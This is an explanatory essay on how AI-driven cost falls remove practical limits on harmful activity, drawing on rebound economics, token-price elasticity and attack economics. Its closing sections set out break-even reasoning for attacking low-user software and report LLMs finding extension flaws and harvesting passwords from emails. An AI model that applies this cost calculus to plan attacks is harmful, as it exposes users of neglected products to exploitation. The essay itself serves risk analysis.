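# AI efficiency and the loss of practical limits on harmful activity

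## How scarcity limits harm without anyone planning it

Many activities that harm or burden other people stay rare mainly because they take money, time or skill, rather than because of the law. Artificial intelligence reduces many of these requirements at once. The number of past incidents may therefore be a poor guide to how often an activity will happen once it becomes easier.

Anyone in England, for example, may write to the local council to oppose a planning application, and no rule limits how many applications one person may oppose. Before AI, few people objected often, because it was hard work. Hannah and Paul George, two residents of Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours fighting a single application, according to a newspaper report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025). They then designed Objector, a service that uses AI to search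 an application for grounds of objection and writes the letter in minutes. Although the right to object has not changed, a resident can now have AI scan every planning notice within three miles of home and object to all of them, as Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide*. One AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes one resident who sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-written, about one housing scheme in the Midlands.

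The effort of objecting was a practical limit, one that comes from an activity's cost or from a shortage of time, skill or staff rather than from a rule. Practical limits hold down volume, the number of attempts, items or decisions in a given period.

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) used the term "latent structural constraints" for limits that are by-products of the technology of the day, as opposed to explicit constraints such as a fence, which somebody builds to keep people out. Surden's example is the paper court file. Files open to the public contained social security numbers and financial details, but anyone who wanted them had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through thousands of pages, so hardly anyone did this on a large scale. That protection weakened when searchable court documents went online, even though no legislature had repealed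 any law.

Surden also explains why policymakers overlook these limits. When unwanted conduct is rare, few people ask what keeps it rare, so the absence of a law does not show that anyone decided to leave the conduct unregulated. These limits also tend to disappear abruptly. A high enough cost stops nearly everyone until a new technology removes it, whereas people can break a law at any time and risk the penalty. Some legal protections against surveillance likewise depended on its high cost.

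The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, is a clearer example than the planning system because it introduced a rule only after the effort of writing applications had stopped keeping their number down. It previously had no annual cap on grant applications per investigator. NIH (2025) then reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, and it set a limit of six per investigator per calendar year. It added that relatively few applications came from people who averaged more than six, so a practical limit can fail because of a few heavy users even when the typical applicant's behavior doesn't change.

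### Five scarce inputs

Cost limits harm because an attempt is pointless if it costs more than it is likely to bring in. An activity's break-even point is the cost at which it just repays the person doing it. Guildford Society's *Planning* notes that a credible planning objection used to require hiring a consultant, which could cost thousands of pounds. That expense made sense only for people with a good deal at stake.

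Staff time limits even organisations that have money, because each attempt takes somebody hours and there are only so many people to assign. The need for skill stops people who have a motive but do not know how to act on it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. It concluded that in the more severe cases, which include court claims and objections to tax valuations, the services had been resilient because of "friction rather than design". Complicated procedures and the legal knowledge they required had determined who submitted anything and how well.

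The need for willing collaborators limits harm because any of them may refuse or report the plan. A lobbyist who wanted a thousand letters from different constituents once had to find a thousand people willing to sign. The audience's limited attention also restrains harm, because a message can't deceive or persuade people who don't read it. The operator of a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease asked the track's followers for help, and they used AI to send the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that the operator boasted the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read.

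The inputs to a harmful scheme cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest one, which economists call the binding constraint, determines how much harmful activity occurs. A scheme that is short of accomplices, for example, gains little from text that costs nothing to produce.

### Load-bearing friction

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the most general account of practical limits in *Levels of Friction* (2025). Friction here means anything that hinders a person from doing something, including paperwork, delay, embarrassment and the risk of arrest. Mowshowitz ranks activities from 0 to 6. Level 0 activities are automatic or heavily subsidised, level 1 activities are legal and easy, and level 2 activities are available but annoying. Levels 3 to 5 run from legal risk to an all-out effort at prevention, and level 6 is physical impossibility. Mowshowitz argues that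 current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1, and sometimes in effect to level 0.

Mowshowitz holds that friction is bad by default. Forms and phone calls waste time, and people leave useful things undone because of them. But some friction is "load bearing", which is to say that an institution depends on it. He gives five reasons why this happens:

- Some acts are destructive, and people want them to be difficult. Fraud and theft are examples.
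- Some arrangements are generous on the understanding that few will exploit them. A shop can offer easy refunds because asking for one is enough of a nuisance that most requests are honest.
- Some acts carry information because they are costly, as a handwritten thank-you note does.
- Some acts use up another person's time or a scarce resource, and the effort works as a price where charging money would be impractical or unacceptable. Job applications are the standard case.
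- Making one option easier while its alternatives stay hard tilts the choice between them.

From this he derives a stronger claim, that changing the level of friction can change the nature of an activity as well as its amount. For example, filing a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and everyone involved counts on that. If AI made filing easy, courts would receive more cases. People who could never have carried out a threat to sue could also make one credibly, and legal provisions that nobody had bothered to enforce would begin to matter. He thinks this kind of change has already happened in software hiring, where public portals receive so many applications that applying through them is useless, and candidates need another route that still takes effort.

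People are slow to notice that something has become easy, and old norms hold for a while before behaviour adjusts. As he describes it, "often this happens slowly, then quickly". A safety record that shows little change in the first year after an activity becomes easier is therefore weak evidence that the volume of that activity will stay the same.

The essay relies on examples, not measurements. The example closest to a test is sports betting in the United States, which moved from level 2 to level 1. There, in Mowshowitz's words, "participation exploded". But advertising and betting apps spread at the same time, so this example does not isolate the effect of convenience. The claim about changes in kind is best treated as a list of things to check for when an activity becomes easier or cheaper.

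The same friction also blocks benign and even desirable conduct, and Surden concedes that structural constraints are over-inclusive in this way. RadicalxChange, a group that favours building up governments' capacity to listen, points out that a fee or a cap restricts a constituent who can finally express a real grievance as much as it restricts a coordinated bot campaign. Schmitz and colleagues observe that friction deters poorer and less digitally literate people most. The rich could always pay someone to write for them, and Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* welcomes AI that gives everyone else the same help.

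Mowshowitz would accept much of this objection. Where friction is necessary, he prefers charging a fee to wasting people's time, because the money goes to someone else while the time is lost. But a fee has the unequal effect that worries Schmitz and colleagues. The objection is strong against using friction to sort good requests from bad, but it does not affect the prediction that volume will change when the friction is removed. It is also a reason to find out who is behind the new volume before counting it as harm. The Sydney submissions overwhelmed a council, for example, but they came from people who wanted to keep their go-kart track.

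### The fixed-volume assumption

Anyone who plans a service or a safeguard has to estimate how much it will handle, and past use is the obvious guide. The fixed-volume assumption is that an activity will continue at its present volume even after it takes less money or effort. People seldom state this assumption, but it shapes their plans. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ties its benefit budgets to historical take-up rates. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that designers of public services expect a certain level of use, and that in practice red tape or ignorance keeps some eligible people from applying. Rules for human oversight of AI also reflect the assumption. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where errors have serious consequences, these rules specify what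 reviewers must do but not how review capacity, the reviewer time available for checking items at the required depth, is to keep pace with a growing volume.

A tool that lowers the error rate can still increase total errors if it leads to more decisions. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. It buys a tool that halves the error rate to 1 per cent, which would mean 100 errors at the old volume. But the tool also makes each decision cheap, so the office starts deciding 50,000 cases a year and makes 500 errors. An evaluator who tested the tool case by case would correctly report that it halved the error rate, even though total errors rose. In this example, total errors exceed the old figure once volume more than doubles.

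That result may be good or bad, depending on what the office is deciding. If the extra 40,000 cases are benefit claims that nobody used to answer, the office may be doing more good than before in spite of the errors. If they are accusations of fraud, the office now wrongly accuses 300 more people a year than it did with the worse tool. Error rates alone are therefore not enough to judge the result. A count of past incidents is not enough either, because when a harmful act has been rare for ten years, the rules and the expense may both have helped keep it rare, and the count does not show how much each contributed.

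### From lower cost to greater harm

A forecast that cheaper activity will do more harm assumes that the activity's cost will fall, that its volume will rise, and that harm will rise with volume. One of these can be true when another is false, but evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all three.

Headline cost figures tend to cover only part of an activity. A Computer Weekly columnist estimates that an AI agent could appeal against a household's council tax band, the valuation that sets its local tax, with one click and for about 12p. The 12p covers preparing and sending the appeal. Other activities include steps that software cannot take, such as attending an appointment in person. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on cheap machine evaluation, argues for measuring the total cost of a usable result within a workflow, not just the price of running the model.

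People don't always do more of something when it becomes easier or cheaper. They may already do as much of it as they want, or something else may hold them back. When greater efficiency does lead to more use, which cancels part of the expected saving, economists call this the rebound effect. Schmitz and colleagues expect requests to rise because people tend to apply when the likely benefit exceeds the trouble. They cite an app for reporting municipal problems in Boston that led to a 33 per cent increase in reports. Their evidence for AI itself is weaker. They collected 84 cases across eleven jurisdictions, but their method does not support a causal conclusion, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Greater ease may not be the whole explanation either. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) observes that chatbots also prompt people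 to act, by offering to draft a complaint that the user had not asked for.

Harm does not necessarily grow in proportion to volume. Schmitz and colleagues judge the observed effects on public services to be moderate so far, and the thousandth copy of a form letter probably adds little to the harm done by the first hundred. But harm can also rise suddenly. According to Schneier on Security, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received so many AI-generated stories in 2023 that it temporarily stopped accepting new submissions, which shut out human authors as well. The burden can also grow without any increase in the number of items. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved longer or more complex requests, while only 50 involved more requests. In the German social courts, some letters ran to over 4,000 pages.

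## When greater efficiency raises total use

Coal is the classic case of lower cost leading to greater use. When the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of coal, and some experts hoped that better engines would make it last longer. Jevons replied that "the very contrary is the truth". James Watt's steam engine burned far less coal than Thomas Newcomen's for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many more industries to adopt, so the country burned more coal in total. Economists call this result the Jevons paradox, or backfire.

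Economists revived the argument in the 1980s. Daniel Khazzoom objected that California's efficiency standards for household appliances did not account for the extra use that lower running costs would bring. Leonard Brookes, chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued more broadly that greater efficiency would raise energy demand across the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this idea the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate. He showed that it holds in standard models of economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, though he did not regard the models as proof. In these models, efficiency makes energy cheaper relative to labour and machinery, so firms use more of it. Efficiency also makes the economy grow, which raises energy use further.

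### The rebound formula

Whether total use rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity used for each one per cent change in price, given here as a positive number. Suppose that a resource such as coal costs p per unit, and that each unit yields e units of a service such as steam power. The service then costs p/e per unit. If demand for it has a constant elasticity h, people will use this much:

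service = A × (p/e)^(−h) = A × p^(−h) × e^h

Here A stands for everything other than price that affects demand. Each unit of the service takes 1/e units of the resource, so the amount of the resource that people use is:

resource = service ÷ e = A × p^(−h) × e^(h − 1)

If p stays the same, use of the service is proportional to e^h, and use of the resource is proportional to e^(h − 1).

When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, resource use falls by about (1 − h) per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if people went on using the same amount of the service. The fraction of the expected saving that is lost, h, is the direct rebound. An elasticity h of 0.3 means a rebound of 30 per cent, and an elasticity above 1 means backfire. For large efficiency gains, the fraction lost is no longer exactly h, but the threshold for backfire is still an elasticity of 1.

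This threshold applies only to the resource. The amount of the service rises whenever h is above 0. Energy economists focus on the resource because burning fuel does the damage. With fraud or harassment, the acts themselves do the damage. These acts correspond to the service in the formula, and the money or computing that offenders use corresponds to the resource. Evidence that demand is too inelastic for a Jevons paradox is therefore not evidence that the number of harmful acts will hold steady.

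Suppose that the cost of each act falls by 90 per cent, which is the same as a tenfold rise in e:

| Elasticity | Number of acts | Total spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | stays level |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | about triples |

At an elasticity of 0.5, offenders as a group spend a third of what they used to, yet carry out more than three times as many acts. An agency that monitored their spending or their use of computing would wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

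Computation in data centres has grown much faster than their electricity use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's data centres performed 550 per cent more computation in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6 per cent more electricity. Energy use later grew faster relative to computation. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), workload rose by 340 per cent between 2015 and 2022, and energy use by 20 to 70 per cent. Not all of the extra computation was a response to lower cost, because people also took up video streaming and cloud services for other reasons.

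Wiesner and colleagues expect the balance to worsen. Demand for earlier services levelled off because people can watch only so much video. They see no such limit on demand for AI models that reason at length before answering, because more computation keeps improving the answers. They therefore argue for caps or taxes on resource use instead of relying on efficiency.

The formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size, because it keeps h constant however far the price falls. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper about cryptocurrencies' electricity use, uses a linear demand curve for part of its analysis. On a linear curve, each one-cent cut adds the same number of units. If the elasticity is 1 at the starting price, a 90 per cent fall multiplies volume by 1.9 on a linear curve and by 10 under the formula. Most estimates of elasticity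 come from much smaller price changes, so they give little indication of which curve is more accurate.

The formula also assumes that the resource is the only cost. If the resource makes up a share s of the cost of each act, the direct rebound is s × h for a small gain in efficiency, and backfire requires an elasticity above 1/s. Suppose writing the messages makes up 10 per cent of the cost of a fraud, and AI makes the writing 90 per cent cheaper. The whole fraud then costs 9 per cent less. At an elasticity of 1, the number of frauds rises by about 10 per cent, whereas it would rise tenfold if writing were the only cost.

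### Evidence from energy and roads

Researchers measure direct rebound in two main ways. Some compare energy use before and after households install more efficient equipment. Others estimate how use responds to fuel prices, assuming that drivers, for example, react the same way to a cheaper mile whether their car burns less fuel or the fuel itself costs less.

Most estimates of the rebound for heating and cooling homes in developed countries lie between about 5 and 40 per cent. For private cars, *Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent. Poorer households respond more strongly. When low-income homes in Britain received efficient heating, the rebound was often close to 100 per cent, because the residents had been living in the cold and used the savings to warm their homes. Residents whose homes are already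 as warm as they like have little reason to use more heat when it becomes cheaper.

Households also use the money they save to buy other goods, which take energy to produce. A meta-analysis of 1,118 estimates from 43 studies put the average household rebound, including such effects, at roughly 41 to 52 per cent.

Estimates for whole economies are higher and less certain. Nobody can observe the same economy with and without an efficiency gain, so researchers often simulate the comparison with a computable general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how easily firms can replace labour or machinery with energy. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-Wide Rebound Effects* (Brockway et al., 2021) reviewed studies that used various methods and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected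 savings. Some models produce backfire.

Economists disagree about how often backfire happens. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found little support for it. They point out that many studies assume that greater efficiency is free, but an efficient appliance often costs more, leaving its owner less money to spend on extra use. They concede that economists do not understand the effects on innovation and growth well. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox Revisited*, judged that the evidence did not establish the paradox but did suggest that economy-wide rebound was larger than most analysts assumed.

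Both sides accept that people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper, and they disagree about whether the rebound exceeds 100 per cent. Their agreement is enough to undermine the fixed-volume assumption, at least for ordinary consumption. The increase in use also depends on how far the cost falls. With an elasticity of 0.3, drivers whose cars go 25 per cent further on each litre will drive about 7 per cent further. At the same elasticity, a 90 per cent fall in the cost of an activity doubles its volume. A response that energy economists would call modest can therefore produce a large increase in use when costs fall as far as AI can reduce them.

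Capacity limits road use, and adding lanes eases that limit without changing any price. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) compared the length of interstate highway lanes in American metropolitan areas with the distance vehicles travelled on them in 1983, 1993 and 2003. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. The paper therefore focused on differences in road building that could be traced to a 1947 highway plan, 1898 railway routes and the routes of early expeditions, none of which was based on forecasts of modern traffic.

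"The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion" found that traffic grew roughly in proportion to road length, so 10 per cent more lanes brought about 10 per cent more driving. The extra traffic came mainly from residents who drove more, commercial haulage and people who moved to the area, and little of it had shifted from other roads. Congestion had limited how much people drove, and each new lane relaxed that limit until traffic filled the lane. A planner who assumed that traffic would stay the same would have wrongly predicted lasting relief from congestion. The new roads still had value because they let people make journeys they wanted to make.

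### What buyers of AI do when prices fall

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how token use responds to price. Its data come mainly from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models from different companies.

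A simple comparison of prices and use understates the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more users. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-source models, which any company with suitable hardware may host. Several companies often sell access to the same model at different prices, so the researchers could compare how much customers bought from each host while model quality stayed the same. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day.

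The estimated elasticity was 0.55 with no adjustment for quality and 1.08 in a comparison of hosts of the same model. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in demand for each model. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the estimate alone cannot show whether the elasticity is above or below the threshold for backfire.

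Demirer and colleagues nevertheless see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run, because their elasticity estimate includes customers who switch hosts. If one host cuts its price and takes a customer from another, its sales rise while the market's total stays the same. Total demand must therefore be less elastic than demand for a single host, and they expect its elasticity to be well below 1. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices.

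The paper's conclusion is about total spending. Its introduction describes the Jevons paradox as a fall in prices that raises the total quantity demanded, which would happen at any elasticity above 0. Its formal derivation uses a stricter condition, that total spending rises, which requires an elasticity above 1. So a finding of no Jevons effect under that condition doesn't rule out a large increase in token use.

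A shorter version of the study appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. Its abstract, which Taylor (2026) reproduces, still reports that the price of a given level of capability has fallen about a thousandfold, but it mentions neither the elasticity nor the Jevons paradox. According to a passage from the article that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms also respond to falling prices by moving to more capable models. The median capability of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a benchmark index during 2025. A buyer who does this may spend as much as before and get better work, but not more of it.

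Two other analyses of OpenRouter data add to the uncertainty. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses licensed records of what individual customers paid, whereas Demirer and colleagues had only advertised prices and total token counts. It reports that using these records changes four of the earlier study's headline findings. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, calls overall demand inelastic but finds signs of a Jevons effect among the cheapest capable models, which customers built into many more tasks. Part of its evidence for inelastic demand is that customers use expensive models heavily, but they may do so because those models are better. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for such differences in quality.

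### A price cut and its aftermath

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 30 July the company cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by about 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI said the new prices would make high-volume work economical at a much greater scale. OpenRouter customers had been getting Luna and Terra at half price since 27 July, so after the cut they paid 90 per cent less for Luna and 60 per cent less for Terra than before either reduction.

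OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares the 19 days of the discount with the 19 days before it. Average daily use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level for Luna and 5.6 times for Terra. Use of Sol, which had no discount in that period, rose to 1.1 times its earlier level. Putting these figures into the rebound formula would give elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

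But those figures include customers who just moved their work from one model to another. According to OpenRouter, about three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. Market shares don't measure how much of the use was new. They always add up to 100 per cent, so one model's share can rise only if another's falls, even when customers are using more of every model.

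OpenAI's volume on OpenRouter nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, which implies that total volume on the marketplace grew by roughly 9 to 15 per cent and that the combined volume of OpenAI's rivals also grew slightly. If total volume would otherwise have stayed flat, the discounts may have created a good deal of new use.

But the marketplace was already growing quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an average increase of about a third each month. At that rate, volume would have grown by about a fifth between the two 19-day periods without any discount. Total use did not visibly exceed its usual growth, which suggests that much of the increase in Luna and Terra came from switching. Growth varies from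 month to month, so the comparison is rough.

About 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who used Luna or Terra during OpenRouter's half-price offer kept using them after it ended, according to OpenRouter. Over the next six days, average daily use of the two models was 1.38 times its level during the offer, even though customers were paying twice as much. OpenAI's own price cuts remained in force. A temporary price cut may therefore have a lasting effect on use, although six days is too short a period to be confident of this.

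Model releases give some further evidence about new use. Demirer and colleagues found that after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew along with use of the new model, while other leading models lost little. Anthropic's more expensive Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, took most of its use from its predecessor. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises this research as showing that new models seldom draw their users from rival developers. The case studies cover only about 20 days before and after each release, and other events in those weeks may have affected the totals.

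### Spending and cloud computing

Figures for company spending look like a clear case of backfire. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reports that the price of a token fell by more than 90 per cent after 2023, while an index of spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. These changes cover different periods, so they cannot be used to calculate an elasticity. The consulting firm Bain has figures for cost and use over the same period. It found that between December 2024 and December 2025 token costs halved and the number of tokens used rose by 450 per cent, which implies that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

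If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5, more than twice the preferred estimate of Demirer and colleagues. But Rogelberg explains that demand was also rising because companies moved to newer models, AI agents took on more complex tasks that needed more tokens per request, and some employers encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year, mostly because better models enter the market, not because sellers cut the prices of existing ones. Buyers therefore get lower prices and more capable models at the same time, and spending totals do not show how much of the growth is due to each.

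Revenue is also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that revenue from business customers grew 32 per cent between June and July 2026, apparently because the company had gained market share. The list-price cut came at the end of July, so it can have contributed very little to that growth.

Budgets can also stop spending from rising. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. But if the price of tokens falls, the same budget buys more of them, so use can still rise under a spending cap.

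Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers by the hour or minute, has a longer record. Hull and Sattath collect three estimates of its demand elasticity. The oldest, based on Amazon's cloud service in 2013, is 1.2. A 2026 study by Jin, Peng and Wang puts the average for different groups of rented machines between 0.63 and 0.94, and a 2025 study by Brand and colleagues finds about 0.5. The two recent studies suggest inelastic demand, but all three estimates are well above 0. None of them measures demand for AI.

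These estimates are a useful check on writers who assume that demand is elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), for example, predicts elastic demand for running AI models because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. The recent cloud studies do not support this prediction, and the short-run evidence on AI is inconclusive, though the prediction may still prove right.

### Why offenders may respond differently

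The elasticities above are for lawful buyers, and offenders may respond more or less strongly. Tokens are often a small part of the cost of an offence, so offenders may respond less to token prices than software developers do.

Costs may also fall much further for offenders than for existing AI customers. OpenRouter's customers were already using AI when its price fell. An offender who used to pay people to write messages saves the difference between the writers' wages and the price of the tokens, which can far exceed any discount on the tokens. When costs fall that far, volume can rise sharply even if elasticity is low.

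OpenRouter's customers are unusual even among lawful buyers. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability, because they chose a service that lets them switch models easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the AI companies' own consumer products.

Token use is also an imperfect measure of how many acts people carry out. A user who consumes five times as many tokens may be doing five times as many tasks, or the same number with a model that works longer on each. For fraud, the second possibility could mean the same number of attempts, each more convincing.

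Short-run estimates also leave out uses that take time to develop. Demirer and colleagues base their estimate on price differences between hosts on the same day, when customers' software and working habits are largely settled. They accept that years of falling prices could lead to much greater use, because firms need time to decide whether and how to adopt AI, and they consider the rapid growth in tokens consistent with this. Someone planning an offence may also need time to learn what the tools can do and how to profit from them.

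*Judgement in the Age of Jev* proposes a Jevons hypothesis for using AI to check and assess work. It predicts that organisations will begin to evaluate things they previously could not afford to evaluate, if the cost falls far enough, enough unmet demand exists and other costs do not dominate. It also allows that routine evaluation may become abundant while difficult or high-stakes evaluation remains scarce. Similarly, simple, repetitive harmful acts could increase steeply while those that still require rare skills or trusted partners change little.

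Elasticity estimates also rely on purchases by people who were already buying at the old price. Some activities begin only when the cost falls below a certain level, so past purchases don't indicate how large they will become.

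## How cheaper attacks bring in new targets and new attackers

Most internet users have never faced an attack that somebody prepared for them personally, although many of them reuse passwords and put off software updates. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, says this is mainly because a tailored attack on an ordinary person usually takes more effort than it is worth. Once attacks become easy enough, cybercriminals can go after people and products that weren't worth the trouble before, and people who lacked the skill to attack anyone can start.

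### Why most people were not worth the effort

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley classified attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example that sending ten million deceptive emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A non-scalable attack takes some effort for each victim, such as an hour spent reading about them, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

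Herley calculated that $2,800 would pay for either 350 million spam emails or one hour of minimum-wage work targeting each of 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make about 900,000 times as much from each person approached. Part of that comes from a higher success rate, and the rest must come from choosing victims with more to lose. Such victims are rare, since wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average, so the attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone else.

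An attack that is cheap to carry out against one person can be expensive to repeat against many. A pet's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, concludes that most assets escape attack "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". An attack is profitable only if the average gain over all attempts, including failures, exceeds the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Attackers are also few. Even if there were two million of them, the two billion people then online would have outnumbered them a thousand to one.

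Suitable victims are hard to find. Suppose an attempt costs $50, a success brings in $1,000, and only one person in 10,000 would yield a success. The attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. To reach that rate, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, even after decades of improvements to mammography, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

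In general, the trait must be T/d times as common among people who would yield a success as in the whole population, where T is the success rate needed to break even and d is the share of the population who would yield a success. Herley wrote before language models existed, but the rule shows how they could affect targeting. If the cost of an attempt falls from $50 to 50 cents, one success in 2,000 is enough to break even, and the trait need only be five times as common. Below 10 cents, attacking everyone is profitable, so the attacker no longer needs a trait to select targets and would expand from a carefully chosen few to the whole population.

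### Breadth, depth and the break-even size

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied similar reasoning to language models. Their model concerns criminals who attack for money and have some technical skill. It leaves out states, which can already afford sophisticated attacks. The value of an attack is:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack

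Preparation means finding a software flaw and building an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between depth, which means putting a lot of effort into one valuable target such as a bank, and breadth, which means using the same attack on millions of people. Ransomware, for example, locks every victim's files and demands payment, whatever the files contain, because studying a million computers one by one would take too much work. A language model can adapt an attack to each victim without taking up a person's time, so Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to combine depth and breadth.

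The formula also explains why attackers have neglected obscure software. An application with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, because somebody still has to understand the program, find a flaw and build the exploit.

Setting the value to zero gives the smallest number of victims that repays the preparation:

break-even number of victims = cost of preparation ÷ profit per victim

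Suppose an attacker expects to make $1 from each user of a vulnerable product. An attack that costs $100,000 to prepare then breaks even at 100,000 users, while one that costs $1,000 breaks even at 1,000. A 99 per cent fall in the cost of preparation therefore makes every product with between 1,000 and 100,000 users worth attacking.

How much the number of attacks grows depends on how many products of that size exist. Consider two invented markets in which attackers go after every product that pays:

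| | Products with over 100,000 users | Products with 1,000 to 100,000 users | Growth in worthwhile targets | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 50 | 25 | 1.5 times | 0.09 |
| Market B | 50 | 5,000 | 101 times | 1.0 |

Attackers in both markets follow the same rule and see the same fall in cost, but the response is small in one market and very large in the other.

An analyst who had seen only smaller price changes would not have noticed the difference between the two markets. A fall in cost from $100,000 to $90,000 affects only products with between 90,000 and 100,000 users. If neither market has products of that size, the analyst would measure an elasticity of zero in both and miss the 5,000 smaller products in Market B.

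The constant-elasticity formula is correct in one special case, when the number of products with more than n users is proportional to n^(−a). The number worth attacking is then proportional to (cost of preparation)^(−a), so the elasticity is a at every cost. Product sizes may roughly follow this pattern, but a forecaster would have to count products to check.

The number of victims can grow more slowly than the number of targets. If the small products in Market B average 5,000 users each and the large ones a million, the number of worthwhile targets rises 101-fold while the number of users exposed rises by half, from 50 million to 75 million. But the makers of small products may be slow to fix flaws. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in little-used browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser), only one developer replied.

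### Prices in 2025

Carlini and colleagues found those flaws while testing the argument about obscure software. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine the code of 200 extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them serious. Model fees totaled $270.

That comes to $90 for each serious flaw. With fewer than 1,000 users per extension, an attacker would have to earn at least 9 cents from each user to recover the fees. The attacker would also have to pay for work the model could not do. The researchers checked the 54 reports by hand, and the model could not build working exploits. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues note that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of similar flaws. They concluded that attacking such small products was probably not profitable yet, but could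 be if equally capable models became much cheaper.

The same paper compared the cost of searching half a million emails for passwords. The emails came from employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Conventional software processed all of them for about $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost between $60 and $100. But a language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of what it reported was correct. The conventional software found slightly more than 300, with just under 70 per cent correct.

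The researchers estimated that the language model was the better buy if a password was worth more than 40 cents, ignoring the cost of sorting out false reports. That figure applies only to this collection, because people emailed passwords more freely then. The gap in cost is unlikely to last. If the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70 per cent a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, a $60 search will cost $1.50 after about three years.

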